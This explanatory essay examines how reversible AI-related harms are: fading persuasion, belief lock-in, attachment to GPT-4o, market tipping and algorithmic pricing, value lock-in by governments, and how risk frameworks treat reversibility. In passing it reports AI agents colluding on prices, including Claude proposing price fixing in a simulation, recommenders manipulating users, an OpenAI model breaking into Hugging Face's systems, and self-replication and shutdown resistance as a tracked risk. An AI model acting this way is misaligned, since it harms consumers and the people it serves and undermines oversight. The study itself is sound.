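The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), so the share that remained could be as low as 3% or as high as a quarter. The humans' remaining effect, 0.4 points, was indistinguishable from zero.

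A single half-life doesn't fit these numbers. If 39% of an effect survived each month, less than 0.01% would be left after ten months, not 14%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different AI models, but it suggests that most of the effect disappears quickly and a small part lasts a long time. An assessor who measures persuasion only once, after a month, could easily misjudge the long-run effect.

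It is unclear from the data why the effect on conspiracy beliefs faded so much less. One possibility is that people keep hearing arguments about taxes and immigration from both sides, which moves them back toward their earlier views, while few people hear a detailed case for their conspiracy theory again.

Persuasion that fades can also have permanent consequences. In a separate experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues let people donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group. About four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on a new donation decision, but the charity had kept the original donations. Similarly, if a chatbot persuades someone a week before an election, that person will vote long before the effect fades.

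Each of these studies tested a short exposure, whereas many people talk to a chatbot every week. Suppose one conversation moves an opinion by 10 points and 40% of any shift remains at the next conversation a month later. If the effects simply add up, the shift grows to about 17 points right after each conversation ($10 / (1 - 0.4)$) and stays near that level while the conversations continue. The effects probably don't add up this neatly, but a system can have a lasting influence on people even if the effect of each conversation fades. That influence would mostly disappear if they stopped using the system, which makes it quite different, for a risk assessment, from a factory closure that persists after the purchasing agent is gone.

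### Do models and users reinforce each other's beliefs?

Influence might last longer if it feeds back into the AI. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that language models learn opinions from people, repeat them authoritatively to people, and then learn them again from what those people write. Beliefs could then become fixed without anyone in power imposing them.

Their mathematical model has one AI and $N-1$ users who all try to estimate the same quantity. Each user makes noisy measurements and also listens to the AI, which in turn has combined what all the users believe. The users treat the AI as an independent source, so they count their own earlier opinions again as if they were new evidence. Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight the AI gives to each user's reported belief and $\lambda_2$ the weight each user gives to the AI's. One round trip from the users to the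 AI and back multiplies the recycled confidence by

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, this factor is 0.25, so the recycled confidence fades and everyone eventually finds the truth. With both weights at 0.2, the factor is 4. Confidence in the first few noisy measurements quadruples with every round trip, while new measurements add too little to correct the early errors. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never settles on the truth when the factor is above 1.

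A large enough number of users would cross the threshold at almost any fixed level of trust, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a large group less, so the weights may shrink as the group grows. They also acknowledge that both fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion counteract the loop.

They then simulated 100 people with different opinions on questions such as whether population decline is good for the young. The simulated people consulted an AI authority that could see everyone's views, and on all four topics they converged near one extreme. However, the same small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, simulated both the people and the authority, so the convergence may reflect that model's tendencies as much as how real people behave.

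Qiu and colleagues measured the diversity of concepts in users' messages in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT models over about a year, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Diversity fell over time among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend also turned downward at each of three dates when the site switched to a newer model version. When they followed heavy users individually, all six measures suggested a decline in diversity after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

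Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occur. A fairly simple alternative explanation is that a new version answers differently, so people may use it for different tasks and type different things, even if no one has changed their mind. The data also contain only messages, and a person can ask a narrower range of questions without holding a narrower range of opinions. Research on social media is also inconclusive. Qiu and colleagues cite trials that found echo chambers and other studies that didn't, and reviews of that literature have reached no firm conclusion. Their hypothesis seems worth testing with randomized trials, which they also recommend, but it shouldn't yet count as an observed irreversible harm.

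### Attachment to GPT-4o

People can also become attached to an AI system itself, which might make a harmful system difficult to withdraw. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, the model that many people had talked to every day for over a year, from ChatGPT. Users protested, some because they felt they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In February 2026, OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT again, this time with two weeks' notice and despite renewed protests. It said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

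Users' attachment to GPT-4o therefore delayed its withdrawal by about six months but didn't prevent it. This lock-in is much weaker than the hospitals' dependence on their purchasing agent, because nothing essential stopped working when GPT-4o was withdrawn and its users could switch to a newer model immediately.

The 0.1% figure offers limited reassurance because it doesn't measure how many people would have liked to use GPT-4o or how much its remaining users minded losing it. Most people used ChatGPT for free and could no longer choose the model. OpenAI's business didn't depend on such a small share of its users, but a smaller company that depends on its most attached customers might keep a harmful product running.

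Users who miss GPT-4o have to get over the loss or find a substitute unless OpenAI brings it back, which it can do as long as it keeps a copy of the model.

### What would it mean to restore someone's preferences?

People may disagree about what it means to restore a changed person, even though everyone can agree on what it means to restore a corrupted database. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob originally never wants to see them, but if the system shows them anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who always wants to see them.

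In their example, Bob returns to his old self as soon as the system stops. Suppose instead that he stays a conspiracy theorist, and a regulator orders the company to repair the damage. Whether the company should try to change Bob back depends on whether it goes by his original preferences or his current ones.

A person's earlier preferences are not always a safe guide to whether a change made by an AI system should be reversed, though they are the natural choice for someone who thinks of reversal as going back. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who dreams of being a poet but would hate it if he became one. An assistant that kept serving his original ambition would push him into a life he dislikes and keep him there. Earlier preferences can also be bad ones. If a user, Bob, was already a conspiracy theorist when he got the system, a system that kept serving his preferences from that time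 would pull him back whenever he began to doubt. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in" and warn that retraining the system on Bob's latest opinions might not help, since he would just express the same ones again.

By Bob's later preferences, there is nothing to repair, and trying to change him back would be a new harm. But this standard rewards the original manipulation, and it favors a system more the more thoroughly the system changes someone. In the example, Bob rates the first conspiracy theory at −100 and each later one at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total is zero after two theories and positive after three.

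A compromise is to ask what Bob would have believed without the system, which the random posts in the 2022 paper were meant to approximate. This standard allows for people changing anyway, but nobody can observe what Bob would have believed. A control group gives only an average, so Hackenburg and colleagues can say that the AI's effect was 1.9 points after several months, but not which participants would have held a different view without it. Under this standard, a system also gets no credit for helping someone become wiser than they would have been alone.

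Informed preferences, the ones a person would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well, are perhaps the most attractive standard. This standard works tolerably for conspiracy theories, because evidence can settle whether a claim is true. It works less well when someone has become more religious or more ambitious, because whoever decides what a well-informed person would want is likely to be influenced by their own values.

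Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards and conclude that each one either permits influence people would object to or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious allows a system to act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to doing nothing. Before deployment, this rule protects Bob from the conspiracy theories, because the original Bob objects to them. But once Bob has changed for good, it prevents the system from changing him back, because the new Bob objects to that. This is a strong reason to assess effects on preferences before release, when people can still say what they want without the system's influence.

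### Is it manipulation or learning?

A lasting change in belief isn't a harm in itself, since people often change their minds permanently and often should. In Costello and colleagues' study, a chatbot changed participants' opinions for at least two months, and most people would call that a success. An assessor therefore needs some way to distinguish manipulation from learning.

Kasirzadeh and Evans propose a test for whether a recommender has learned to exploit its influence on users. They ask whether it would have made the same recommendation if its recommendations couldn't change what users want. In their simulation, it would have shown left-wing users fewer right-wing posts, because those posts were useful to it only for how they changed those users. But a good teacher would also fail this test, because teachers choose lessons for their effect on students. Carroll and colleagues (2024)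 similarly note that the formulas they use to describe Bob's slide into conspiracy theories could equally describe a change that most people would welcome.

Accuracy helps separate the two cases, but the person affected may be unable to judge it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether people felt the persuader had lied ($r = 0.05$). So if someone says they learned a lot from a chatbot, that is weak evidence that they did. An assessor has to check the claims independently and ask whether the person knew the system was trying to persuade them.

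Trying to protect people from influence by preventing all change in their preferences would be a mistake. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences and giving it an incentive to preserve them. A system with an incentive to preserve preferences might hide good arguments from people, which would lock in their opinions.

A more practical goal is to restore people's ability to reconsider. The company could show Bob what its system recommended and why, correct the false claims, and let him use a feed that doesn't adapt to him. A regulator wouldn't have to choose his opinions. These steps won't work if he refuses to look, but an assessor can at least check whether these options exist, what they cost and how many people use them.

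## When does a lead in a market or in political power become permanent?

Bob can switch to a feed that doesn't adapt to him only if some company still offers one. In some markets, each advantage a seller gains makes the next one easier to get, until customers have little real choice. Economists say such a market has tipped. A few researchers have a similar worry about governments, and think AI could let one hold power far longer than any has so far.

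### How an advantage sustains itself

Google Search is probably the best-documented case, because an American court has examined it since 2020. The court ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. A year later, in its opinion on remedies, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described how the advantage feeds itself:

1. More data about users lets a search engine improve its results.
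2. Better results attract more users and raise the income from each search.
3. More users and better-targeted ads attract more advertisers.
4. More advertisers bring in more revenue.
5. The revenue pays for improvements and for placement on phones and browsers, which bring in more data.

The first step is data feedback. The court calls the whole loop "network effects". These are a form of Arthur's increasing returns, but here the leader can also use its gains to keep rivals out.

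In 2020, Google received nearly 90% of American searches. One of its ranking models used 13 months of searches and clicks, and Microsoft's Bing, Google's largest rival, would have needed more than 17 years to collect as much data. This gap matters most for rare searches, because a search engine that has never received a query has no record of which answers earlier users found helpful. In a week's sample of 3.7 million distinct phrases, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

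Google also controlled distribution. In 2021, it paid $26.3 billion to browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers to be the default search engine, and about half of American searches passed through these defaults, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). The brief is one side's account, but it takes these figures from the court's findings. Changing a default takes only a few taps, yet people rarely do it, and many don't know that a default exists. A market can therefore stay locked in even when switching takes each person very little effort.

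Finally, a lead becomes harder to reverse if rivals leave the market or never enter it, because a company that has closed can't benefit when a court later opens the market. Neeva, a search company founded by a former Google executive, raised money, built its own index of the web and could answer 60% of queries on its own. It closed its search engine within four years of launch, partly because it couldn't get good placement on devices. The court also found that Google's payments to Apple, $20 billion in 2022, discouraged Apple from building its own search engine.

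### How a purchasing agent can eliminate its own suppliers

Google's managers negotiated those contracts deliberately, but the hospitals' purchasing agent drove two drip-bag suppliers out of business without planning to. To see why this is hard to reverse, suppose each of the three suppliers has one factory that sells only to the hospital group, which buys 900,000 bags a year. Each factory has fixed costs of $300,000 a year and spends another $1 on every bag. If the group splits its orders equally, each factory makes 300,000 bags a year at an average cost of $2 per bag.

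One factory then offers a small discount, and the agent gives it half the orders. That factory's average cost falls to $1.67 a bag, while the other two, with 225,000 bags each, now need $2.33 to break even. When the agent compares prices the next year, it has an even better reason to choose the same factory. Eventually the other two close, and the survivor makes all 900,000 bags at $1.33 each.

Now the survivor can raise its price. A newcomer that expects to win a third of the orders needs $2 a bag, and it knows that the survivor could undercut that price and still make money. So the survivor can charge $2 with little fear of competition, and the hospitals pay $600,000 a year more than the bags cost to make. Keeping a second factory in business would have added only $300,000 a year in fixed costs, so the hospitals would have paid less if competition had held prices near cost.

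### Can pricing software keep prices high by itself?

Sellers use software too, and it can learn to avoid competing. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two pricing programs compete in a simulated market. Each learned by trial and error which price earned the most, given both sellers' prices in the previous round. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they couldn't communicate, but they still learned to charge high prices. This gave them roughly 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopoly would have earned over ordinary competitors.

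The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its own price in response, which made the discount unprofitable, and both prices climbed back over the next several rounds. This recovery matters more for reversibility than the high price does. If the two sellers had been charging too much by accident, one could have gained by undercutting the other, and prices would have fallen.

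The simulation has limits. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, and at one price change a day, 500,000 rounds would take more than 1,300 years. However, a company could train its program in a simulation first. Cooperation also weakened as the researchers added sellers.

Language models don't need this long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices for competing firms, using plain-English instructions that never mentioned collusion. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high the prices went. The models' written reasoning suggested that the high prices were partly a way to avoid a price war. An assessor therefore can't rule out collusion just because the instructions don't mention it.

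Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, reported a cruder case in February 2026. It had Claude Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending-machine business against other AI models, with instructions to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance. Claude proposed fixing prices to its competitors, and they agreed. Courts already deal with explicit agreements like this between people, which leave a record. The silent coordination in the other two experiments would be much harder to prove.

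Evidence from real markets is more limited. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German gas stations and found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software. This fits the simulations, but the researchers had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in their pricing.

The rent-setting algorithm that Chan and colleagues mention belongs to RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, mainly over shared information rather than learned retaliation. Competing landlords gave the software private data about their leases, and RealPage used the pooled data to recommend rents to all of them.

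The two sides agreed to settle in November 2025. RealPage promised to stop using competitors' private data when it recommends rents, and to train its models only on private data that is at least a year old. It also agreed to redesign features that discouraged rent cuts and to accept a monitor. It admitted no wrongdoing and paid no penalty.

The agreement changes future recommendations but doesn't return any rent. In a separate class action, a group of landlords agreed to pay tenants more than $141 million. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2024 that pricing software cost American renters $3.8 billion in 2023, so those payments cover less than 4% of one year's estimated loss. The estimate could be well off, and because these landlords settled, no trial has tested it against them. But even if the true loss was a tenth as large, the payments would cover less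 than half of it. Tenants will probably never recover most of what they overpaid, even though RealPage can change its software within months.

### What a court can restore

The Google case shows what happens when a court tries to undo an advantage that has built up for more than a decade. The federal government and a group of states asked the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser and to stop it from paying for default placement. The court refused both requests and ordered milder remedies, for a term of six years:

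| Source of Google's advantage | What the court ordered | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive contracts | Google may not demand exclusivity, and partners may change their default every year | Google may still pay to be the default |
| Data | Google must give qualified rivals a one-time copy of some of its index data, and some data about users' searches | Google keeps its own copy and collects more |
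| Quality of results | Google must supply rivals with search results for five years, for up to 40% of their queries in the first year and fewer later | Rivals must build their own search technology |
| Chrome | No sale | Google keeps the browser, which uses Google Search by default |

Data is unusually easy to redistribute because Google can hand over a copy and keep using the original. The court found that even a little more data noticeably improves small search engines, so sharing a modest amount may help. But nobody can copy users' habits or give a rival the ten years of investment it didn't make. The court aimed to give rivals a fair chance from now on, which is a more modest goal than restoring the market that would have existed without the illegal contracts. It didn't try to work out what Google's share of that market would have been.

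The court accepted that phone and browser makers would tend to stay with Google as long as it could pay them more than anyone else. It still allowed the payments, because it expected that ending them would badly hurt those companies and in some cases cripple them. Once enough outsiders depend on an arrangement, the harm they would suffer if it ended becomes a reason to keep it. The hospitals had this problem when other departments came to rely on the purchasing agent's records.

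The U.S. Department of Justice has appealed this point. It argues that a court must first ensure that a remedy restores competition, and may consider harm to third parties only when choosing among remedies that would work. According to Dreid (2026), in *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, the states involved told the appeals court that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Neither argument settles the trial court's worry about harm to browser makers, since the court admitted that it couldn't predict with any certainty whether that harm would occur. The court offered to reconsider a ban if its other remedies don't restore competition.

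Google has appealed as well. Its vice president Mulholland (2026) argues in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* that people use Google because they want to, and that browser makers choose it for its quality. The court did find that Google's results are better, but it also found that data from the illegal contracts helped make them better. Google's quality today therefore doesn't show that it would have won a fair contest.

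Restoring competition through the courts is slow. The US government sued Google in October 2020 over arrangements that, in Apple's case, dated from 2005. *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (MLex, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the judge declined to suspend the remedies during the appeal, partly because data sharing was "still months away". *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027. Nobody can yet tell whether the remedies work. Even if they do, more than six years will have passed between the complaint and any real recovery by rivals, and an assessor estimating when competition could be restored should include those years.

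New technology may do more than the court to restore competition in search. No witness at the 2023 trial described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 hearing did, and tens of millions of people now ask chatbots questions they once typed into Google. The court therefore extended its ban on exclusive contracts to Google's own AI products, and it let AI companies that plan to compete in search qualify for the shared data and results. A market that one company seems to have won permanently can reopen for reasons nobody foresaw, though that company may use its profits from the old market to win the new one too.

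### Short leads and durable customers

The lead in AI models, unlike the lead in search, seems to change hands often. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, counted 17 changes of lead on its capabilities index from February 2024 through June 2026. The median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. If data feedback worked for AI models as it does for search, the leader should have pulled further ahead with each new model. On this measure it hasn't, which is good evidence against the idea that whoever leads in AI this year will lead permanently.

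But the index measures what models can do, not who buys them. Suppose the hospitals' purchasing agent runs on one company's model, and a rival releases a better one that would save them $3,000 a week. Switching costs $60,000, because staff have to test the new model on every kind of order. If the rival's lead were permanent, the switch would pay for itself in 20 weeks. If the hospitals expect the lead to last only seven weeks, they would save just $21,000, so they keep their current model. Frequent changes of lead can therefore protect a company that already has customers, because those customers have little reason to switch if they expect the new model to be overtaken before the savings cover the cost.

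Whether a market lead becomes permanent depends on how much it costs customers to switch. If hospitals' software could use any AI model and switching cost $5,000, they would move whenever a better model appeared, and no company could rely on keeping them. To judge whether an AI company's position is reversible, an assessor needs to know what its customers would have to pay to leave and who controls the defaults on their devices. A ranking of models shows neither. Even frequent changes at the top of the ranking don't show that new companies can enter the market, because the lead could be passing among the same three or four companies.

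### Could a government preserve its values indefinitely?

A company that dominates a market still has to obey the courts, but a government that controls the courts, the police and the army may not have to obey anyone. In the past, such governments have ended partly because leaders died, successors wanted something different, soldiers refused to shoot, or a stronger country invaded. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do essentially all the mental work people do, could remove these vulnerabilities. They think it would make it feasible for institutions to pursue one set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

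Their argument needs four premises:

- The regime can store its values exactly. Digital files don't age as people do, and a computer can repair damage by comparing copies. If each of three copies of a digit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong between checks, two of them go wrong together only about three times in a million, and more copies reduce the risk further.
- AI systems will reliably pursue those values. Someone has to solve the problem of making AI do what its makers intend, and the solution has to keep working as the systems build their successors.
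- The systems can replace the officials, soldiers and engineers on whom every government has depended, so that nobody's refusal matters.
- No outside power can overthrow the regime, either because it rules everywhere or because it can defend itself against everyone else.

Finnveden and colleagues claim that this would be possible, not likely. The first premise is the safest, since engineers already store data this way. The second is much less certain, and it is awkward for anyone who worries about both rebellious AI and permanent dictatorship, because a dictator whose AI systems don't obey can't use them to lock anything in.

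MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add a reason to think that decisive choices could come quickly. They estimate that the total mental work done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than that done by people. They argue that once the two are about equal, research would speed up enough to fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years. Courts, elections and human thought wouldn't speed up to match. They calculate that the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours at ten times the speed. They fear that a small group controlling the most capable AI could take power in such a period, before slower institutions react. This argument depends on AI being able to replace human researchers, and they acknowledge that fields with slow or expensive experiments would speed up less.

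A regime can last for very long periods only if its yearly risk of collapse is tiny. With a 1% risk each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a century but only about a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it must keep the yearly risk below about one in 1.4 million, including the risk from threats its founders didn't foresee. One overlooked weakness could therefore invalidate a claim that a regime will last a million years while barely weakening the claim that it will last a hundred.

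Political power doesn't have to last a million years to count as permanent in a risk assessment, though. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk, alongside human extinction, because humanity could never recover its full potential. A regime that fell after 200 years wouldn't meet that definition, but nobody alive at its start would live to see it end.

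Historically, social change has rarely followed one mechanism for long, which is a more general reason for doubt. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes this objection to two other scenarios, in which people gradually lose influence to AI. Both scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that restrains it, and in both, society moves toward disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects some people to organize against such changes and others to organize against those opponents. Countries would also adopt AI at different speeds. People's expectations can also change the outcome. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and people may start to resist an AI-run state long before anyone can build one.

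Applied to lock-in, this objection is strong while a government is still gaining power. Building an automated army takes years, and rivals and officials can see what it would mean for them. The objection is weaker once the army exists, because the people who might have resisted no longer have anything the regime needs. Jedlička also lists path dependence and lock-in among the mechanisms that shape how societies respond to AI, so a variety of mechanisms doesn't guarantee that change will continue. Expectations can also encourage lock-in, since governments that believe the first to build such an army will rule forever have a reason to race for it.

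The fourth premise is perhaps the easiest to influence today. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centers and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping advanced AI available to many parties within each country. These measures would make it harder for any one group to gain an unbeatable lead, and they would help as much against a regime that could last thirty years as against one that could last a million.

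## Where do current AI risk frameworks put reversibility?

Most of the rules that governments and AI companies have written for rating AI harms mention reversibility, but they use it for different purposes. Some count it as part of severity, others use it to decide whether a rule applies, and a few leave it out of the rating.

### Irremediability as part of severity

The oldest of these approaches, the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, predates today's AI systems. The principles, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set out what companies should do about harm to people. A company that follows them judges the severity of a harm by its scale (how grave it is), scope (how many people it affects) and irremediability (how hard it is to restore those people's enjoyment of their rights).

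According to the UN's 2012 guide to the principles, a harm can be severe on one of these grounds alone. If the hospitals' purchasing agent leaks the psychiatric records of 40 patients, the harm can be severe despite the small number, because an employer who has read the records can't be made to forget them. The UN also notes that harms of great scale or scope are often harder to remedy, so the three properties overlap. The principles contain no formula for combining them, so a hospital that must choose between addressing the leak and addressing a day's delay for 10,000 patients has to use its own judgment.

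The principles also use irremediability to set priorities. A company that can't address every harm at once should start with the most severe, or with those that delay would make irremediable. Suppose the last two clerks who know the hospitals' old ordering procedure plan to retire in eight weeks. Nobody has come to harm yet, so a ranking by current severity would put this near the bottom. But the clerks could write the procedure down in a few days now, and perhaps nobody could do so after they leave. This may be the most useful part of the principles for long-running AI agents, because the changes they make are often easy to undo at first.

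The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization of 46 countries, adapted this approach in HUDERIA, its 2024 method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors consider the scale, scope and reversibility of a possible harm, along with its probability. "Reversibility" suits a method that also covers institutions better than the UN's term, which is about restoring people. The UN's term is still safer when the victim is a person, as with the leaked psychiatric records.

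### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's federal government wrote reversibility into the descriptions of its severity levels. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, departments must assess software that makes or supports administrative decisions, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. In the version of the directive from April 2023, each of the four levels came with a description of the effects that its decisions will often have:

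- Level I (little to no impact): "reversible and brief"
- Level II (moderate impact): "likely reversible and short-term"
- Level III (high impact): "difficult to reverse" and "ongoing"
- Level IV (very high impact): "irreversible and perpetual"

Software may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. A Level IV system also needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of the cabinet.

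These descriptions tie reversibility to duration, although how long a harm lasts doesn't always match how reversible it is. Suppose software wrongly refuses someone a visitor visa, and an officer corrects the mistake a month later. The refusal was brief and easy to reverse, which sounds like Level I or II. But if the applicant missed a funeral during that month, correcting the refusal can't undo that loss.

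In the May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, officials answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and the percentage of points they reach determines the system's impact level. Level II starts at 26%, Level III at 51% and Level IV at 76%. A group of 20 questions about impact covers reversibility and duration, as well as rights, health, economic interests and the environment.

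The impact questions together are worth at most 52 points, or 31% of the total. A system with the worst possible answer to all of them, and no points elsewhere, would be in Level II. Level IV, which the directive associates with irreversible effects, requires 129 points, so at least 77 must come from questions on other subjects, such as the data the system uses and how its algorithm works. A real system would get some points from those questions, but irreversible effects alone can't put it in Level IV.

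Good safeguards can also lower the level. If a department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, it may deduct 15% from its risk score. A system with 90 risk points would drop from 53%, in Level III, to 45%, in Level II. The same deduction applies whether the mitigation points come from measures that make decisions easier to undo, such as a process for challenging them, or from consultation and data quality measures, which may prevent mistakes but don't help anyone recover from them.

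The instructions for unknown answers are a bigger problem. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells officials who don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. A department that has never tried to undo one of its software's decisions could therefore record the effects as more reversible than they are. For most questions this might only make the score a little too low, but for reversibility it removes the warning when nobody has checked whether recovery is possible.

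In May 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat wrote that reversibility and expected duration were the criteria that distinguished the levels. By May 2026, it wrote only that levels "also vary" with these criteria and with the system's context and data, a description that fits the scoring better.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed to move reversibility from a remark about typical effects into the definition of each impact level. Level III, for example, would cover "high, difficult to reverse and potentially ongoing impacts". These definitions leave no obvious place for a grave harm that officials can reverse quickly, or for a mild one that they can't reverse at all.

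### A criterion that can't distinguish between harms

The EU's AI Act comes closer to treating reversibility as a separate property. The Act puts strict requirements on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and Article 7 lets the European Commission add uses to the high-risk list. Article 7(2) lists eleven criteria for that decision. One is the extent of the possible harm, in particular its intensity and how many people it could affect. Another is whether the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means available to correct it.

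However, under the same criterion, outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily reversible, even when they are easy to reverse in practice. The Commission can add a use only if it threatens one of those three things, so every harm that could justify an addition automatically counts as not easily reversible. The criterion therefore doesn't distinguish between a wrongful job rejection that a recruiter reverses within the hour and one that keeps the applicant out of a career.

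The proviso sensibly prevents a company from arguing that violating someone's rights is acceptable because a court can fix it later. But it also means the criterion can't help the Commission decide which of two threats to health is worse. Two other criteria are more informative about recovery: whether people can realistically opt out of the outcome, and what redress they have under existing law.

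Irreversibility appears again in the Act's definition of a "serious incident", which a company has to report. The definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, whether or not they are reversible. It also covers disruptions of critical infrastructure, but only if they are both serious and irreversible. A serious blackout that engineers can reverse therefore doesn't qualify as an infrastructure disruption, although it might still qualify because of the injuries or property damage it causes.

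### OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's plan for detecting dangerous abilities in its models and putting safeguards in place. OpenAI tracks an ability most closely if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". "Net new" means that people couldn't already cause the harm in the same way without frontier AI. "Instantaneous or irremediable" means that people feel the harm immediately or that it is inevitable because of "a lack of feasible measures to remediate". OpenAI says that a similar framework from Meta partly informed these five criteria.

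The word "or" makes this a weaker test of reversibility than it may seem:

- A sudden harm passes, even if people can repair it completely.
- A slow harm passes only if there is no feasible way to repair it.

The test therefore excludes only harms that are both slow and repairable. There is a reasonable case for excluding them, since a company has time to respond to them after release. But many changes that start out slow and repairable don't stay that way, like the hospitals' dependence on their purchasing agent, so the result depends on when someone applies the test. The test also doesn't specify who must be able to carry out the repair, so a measure that is feasible for a government but not for the victims might count.

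OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The definition does not depend on whether the harm can be reversed, so a $300 billion loss qualifies whether the economy recovers in two years or never.

A risk can also be very hard to reverse and still not qualify for OpenAI's higher tier. OpenAI put "autonomous replication and adaptation", a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources, in a lower tier for risks that need more research. If a model did this on a large scale, it might be extremely hard to undo, but OpenAI considered its account of how the harm would happen too immature. It put AI self-improvement in the higher tier, partly because it saw the risk as "potentially irremediable". Irremediability therefore helps a risk qualify, but only if OpenAI can also explain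 and measure the risk. Gradual lock-in would be at a disadvantage because researchers are still working out how to measure it.

The same update dropped manipulation, a risk that may be partly reversible. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead handle it through its terms of service, which restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and by monitoring use after release. The "instantaneous or irremediable" test could explain this decision, because shifts in opinion can fade, as most of the effect did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment. But an election decided by those shifts is harder to undo, so whether manipulation passes the test depends on whether the harm is the changed opinion or what people did because of it. Another of the five criteria, such as measurability, could explain the decision just as well.

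OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. By then, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was still using the old thresholds on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It gave the model this rating because, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating depends on what a model can do, regardless of how long the victims of an attack would need to recover.

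OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes further changes. OpenAI now thinks companies should train their most advanced models without live internet access, and it has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its next stage. Training offline helps with reversibility because a model's mistakes stay on computers that OpenAI controls and can reset. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the rewritten framework yet, so the 2025 criteria are the latest public version.

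### What Anthropic tells Claude

Unlike the frameworks above, which people use to judge AI systems, Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants Claude to judge its own actions. When a request could cause harm, Claude should consider how likely the harm is, how severe and reversible it would be, and how many people it would affect. The constitution doesn't assign points to these factors. It lists severity and reversibility together, so a reader can't tell whether a permanent harm should count twice or whether permanence is just one reason to call a harm severe.

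Claude should also consider reversibility when someone asks for help gaining power, including the chance that a group could entrench itself almost permanently. Reversibility matters too when Claude works on its own. It should take special care before destructive actions, because that is usually when pausing to ask a human is most worth the delay.

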